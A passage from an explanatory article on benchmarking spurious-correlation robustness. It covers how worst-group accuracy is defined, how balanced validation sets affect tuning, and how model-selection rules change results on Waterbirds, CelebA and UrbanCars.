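| Both conflict | 31.3% | −65.8 |

The gaps show which cue the classifier relies on, but a single worst-group accuracy doesn't. Here the background matters more than the object, and together they reduce accuracy by more than the sum of their separate effects. The benchmark's creators wanted this detail because some methods reduce reliance on one cue while increasing reliance on the other.

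A smaller gap can also come from a lower baseline. In the comparison by Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues, a method called PGI is 95.7% accurate in distribution and 34.0% accurate in the hardest condition, a gap of −61.7 points. Another method, George, is 97.9% and 35.2% accurate, a gap of −62.7 points. PGI has the smaller gap, but George is more accurate in both conditions.

"Worst-group accuracy" also has two meanings on this benchmark. Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues add the largest gap to the in-distribution accuracy. The result is the accuracy in the hardest of the three conflict conditions, averaged over city and country cars. Bai and colleagues take the lowest of all eight group accuracies in each training run. For the ERM classifier in the table, the first definition gives 31.3% and the second gives 27.4%. For the ERM model in their main comparison, the figures are 28.5% and 20.4%.

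SPARE's reported worst-group accuracy does not match the stated rule, which subtracts the largest gap from in-distribution accuracy. The rule gives 87.7% (96.6% minus 8.9 points), but the paper lists 76.9%. The published numbers for JTT, a method that gives extra weight to examples an initial model got wrong, do follow the rule (95.9% minus 40.1 points is 55.8%). SPARE's lower figure may be a minimum over the eight groups, or one of the numbers may be wrong.

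Ranking SPARE's 76.9% against the 71.9% that Bai and colleagues report for their method, GRIT, would therefore be a mistake. The definitions may differ. The models also differ, since SPARE trains a whole network while GRIT fits a simple classifier to fixed features. Bai and colleagues also have only 125 test images in each group, so the 95% confidence interval for one group at 72% accuracy is about ±8 points.

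### Balanced validation sets make tuning easier

Two papers can use the same test set and compute the average the same way, but still differ in how they chose their models. The Waterbirds validation set is balanced like its test set, and about 133 of its 1,199 images show waterbirds on land. If it followed the training proportions, about 14 would. For a model with 90% accuracy on that group, the standard error is 2.6 points with 133 images and 8.0 points with 14.

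Sagawa and colleagues balanced the validation set so that they could compare training methods with stable settings. They warned that developers typically split off part of the training data at random instead. They expected tuning by worst-group accuracy to be harder and noisier with a skewed validation set.

A balanced validation set also helps researchers who never look at the group labels. Suppose a change in settings lowers accuracy on waterbirds on land by 30 points. Accuracy on the whole waterbird class then falls by 15 points on the balanced set, which is easy to notice, but by only 1.5 points on a set with the training proportions. The balanced set therefore provides information about the background even if its images are labeled only by type of bird.

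In SubpopBench, Yang, Zhang and colleagues tested DFR, which retrains a network's last layer on validation data, in a setting where methods had no attribute labels and could balance only the classes. On Waterbirds, DFR reached a worst-group accuracy of 89.0%, compared with 70.0% for a method that balances the classes in the training data. On CelebA, where the validation set is skewed, DFR scored 73.7% and the other method 74.1%. DFR's advantage on Waterbirds probably came from the validation set, whose designers had already removed the correlation between bird and background.

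Retraining on this validation set also provides more rare examples, because it has more than twice as many waterbirds on land as the training set, which has 56. Most of the other methods used the validation set only for tuning, so Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing SPARE with a version of DFR that retrains on balanced training data. Hill and colleagues' 2025 study of last-layer retraining concluded that the technique works mainly because the held-out data are better balanced across groups.

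### How much does the selection rule matter?

In 2021, Idrissi and colleagues reported losing 15.6 points when they chose models by average accuracy, which led many researchers to regard group labels in the validation set as essential. Yang, Zhang and colleagues later tested rules for choosing models without such labels. For each rule, they stopped each model where its validation score under that rule was highest, then compared its worst-group test accuracy with that of the best possible stopping point.

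| Rule for choosing the stopping point | Waterbirds | CelebA | CheXpert (chest X-rays) | Mean of 12 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest accuracy on the worst class | −0.8 | −5.0 | −0.4 | −2.4 |
| Highest mean of the class accuracies | −1.3 | −4.4 | −1.3 | −3.4 |
| Highest overall accuracy | −7.2 | −18.6 | −30.9 | −10.2 |

Choosing models by their worst-class accuracy lost only 2.4 points on average, so much of the harm from the usual rule comes from ignoring differences between classes. This is encouraging for developers who have no attribute labels. The Waterbirds result is weaker evidence than the CelebA result, because the balanced validation set makes every rule in the table more sensitive to the background. On CelebA, the worst-class rule still lost 5 points.

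Bai and colleagues isolated the effect of the rule by applying two rules to the same validation images. GRIT uses pairs of images that show the same car with a different background or a different second object. It uses the differences within these pairs to estimate which directions in the feature space reflect the background and second object, then removes those directions before fitting the classifier. Validation data determine how many directions to remove and when to stop training.

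The researchers chose these settings by either worst-group accuracy or accuracy weighted by each group's share of the training data, and did the same for ERM and for a method that penalizes different predictions within a pair. The two methods that use pairs had 128 pairs of each kind.

| Method on UrbanCars | Worst group, chosen by worst group | Worst group, chosen by reweighted average | Reweighted average, chosen by worst group | Reweighted average, chosen by reweighted average |
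|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 20.4% | 15.3% | 83.1% | 94.6% |
| Consistency penalty | 68.3% | 29.9% | 87.5% | 97.2% |
| GRIT | 71.9% | 51.7% | 89.3% | 95.5% |

Changing the model-selection rule lowered worst-group accuracy by 20 points for GRIT and by 38 for the other pair method, the consistency penalty. The consistency penalty did so badly under the second rule because the reweighted average is higher for models that use the background and the object, which are right 95% of the time. In 12 of 15 cases across different sets of pairs, that rule selected the weakest penalty available, making the method nearly the same as ERM.

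GRIT leads the consistency penalty by 3.6 points under one rule and by 21.8 under the other. Both comparisons are fair, but the smaller lead applies to developers who can measure every group during tuning, and the larger one applies to developers who tune for accuracy on data like their training set.

The choice of rule even changed the conclusion about which pairs to collect. Under the first rule, GRIT had a worst-group accuracy of 67.9% with a mix of 54 background pairs and 202 object pairs, above the 56.7% and 43.8% it had with only one kind of pair. Under the second rule, the mix gave 42.8%, below the 49.3% and 44.0% from the single kinds.

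### Should validation data resemble the training data?

The main argument for a skewed validation set is that it is more realistic. A developer with 56 examples of a rare group can't set aside 133 more for tuning, and would probably want to train on them if they existed. A benchmark that includes them for validation will favor methods that need careful tuning. It may also make a method seem to work without group information when the validation set indirectly provides it.

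A skewed validation set adds noise that has little to do with the training methods. A good method can lose to a worse one because of an unlucky choice of settings. The problem would be especially bad on UrbanCars, where a validation set of 1,000 images at the training proportions would have only two or three in which both cues conflict with the label. That is too few to choose settings by worst-group accuracy.

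The choice of validation set should depend on the claim. A balanced set suits a comparison of what training methods can achieve with good settings. If the claim is that a method works without group information, the validation set should have the same group proportions as the training data, and the researchers should repeat the tuning on several random splits to show how much the chosen settings vary. The test set can stay balanced in both cases, because measuring the rare group well at the end doesn't help the method during training.
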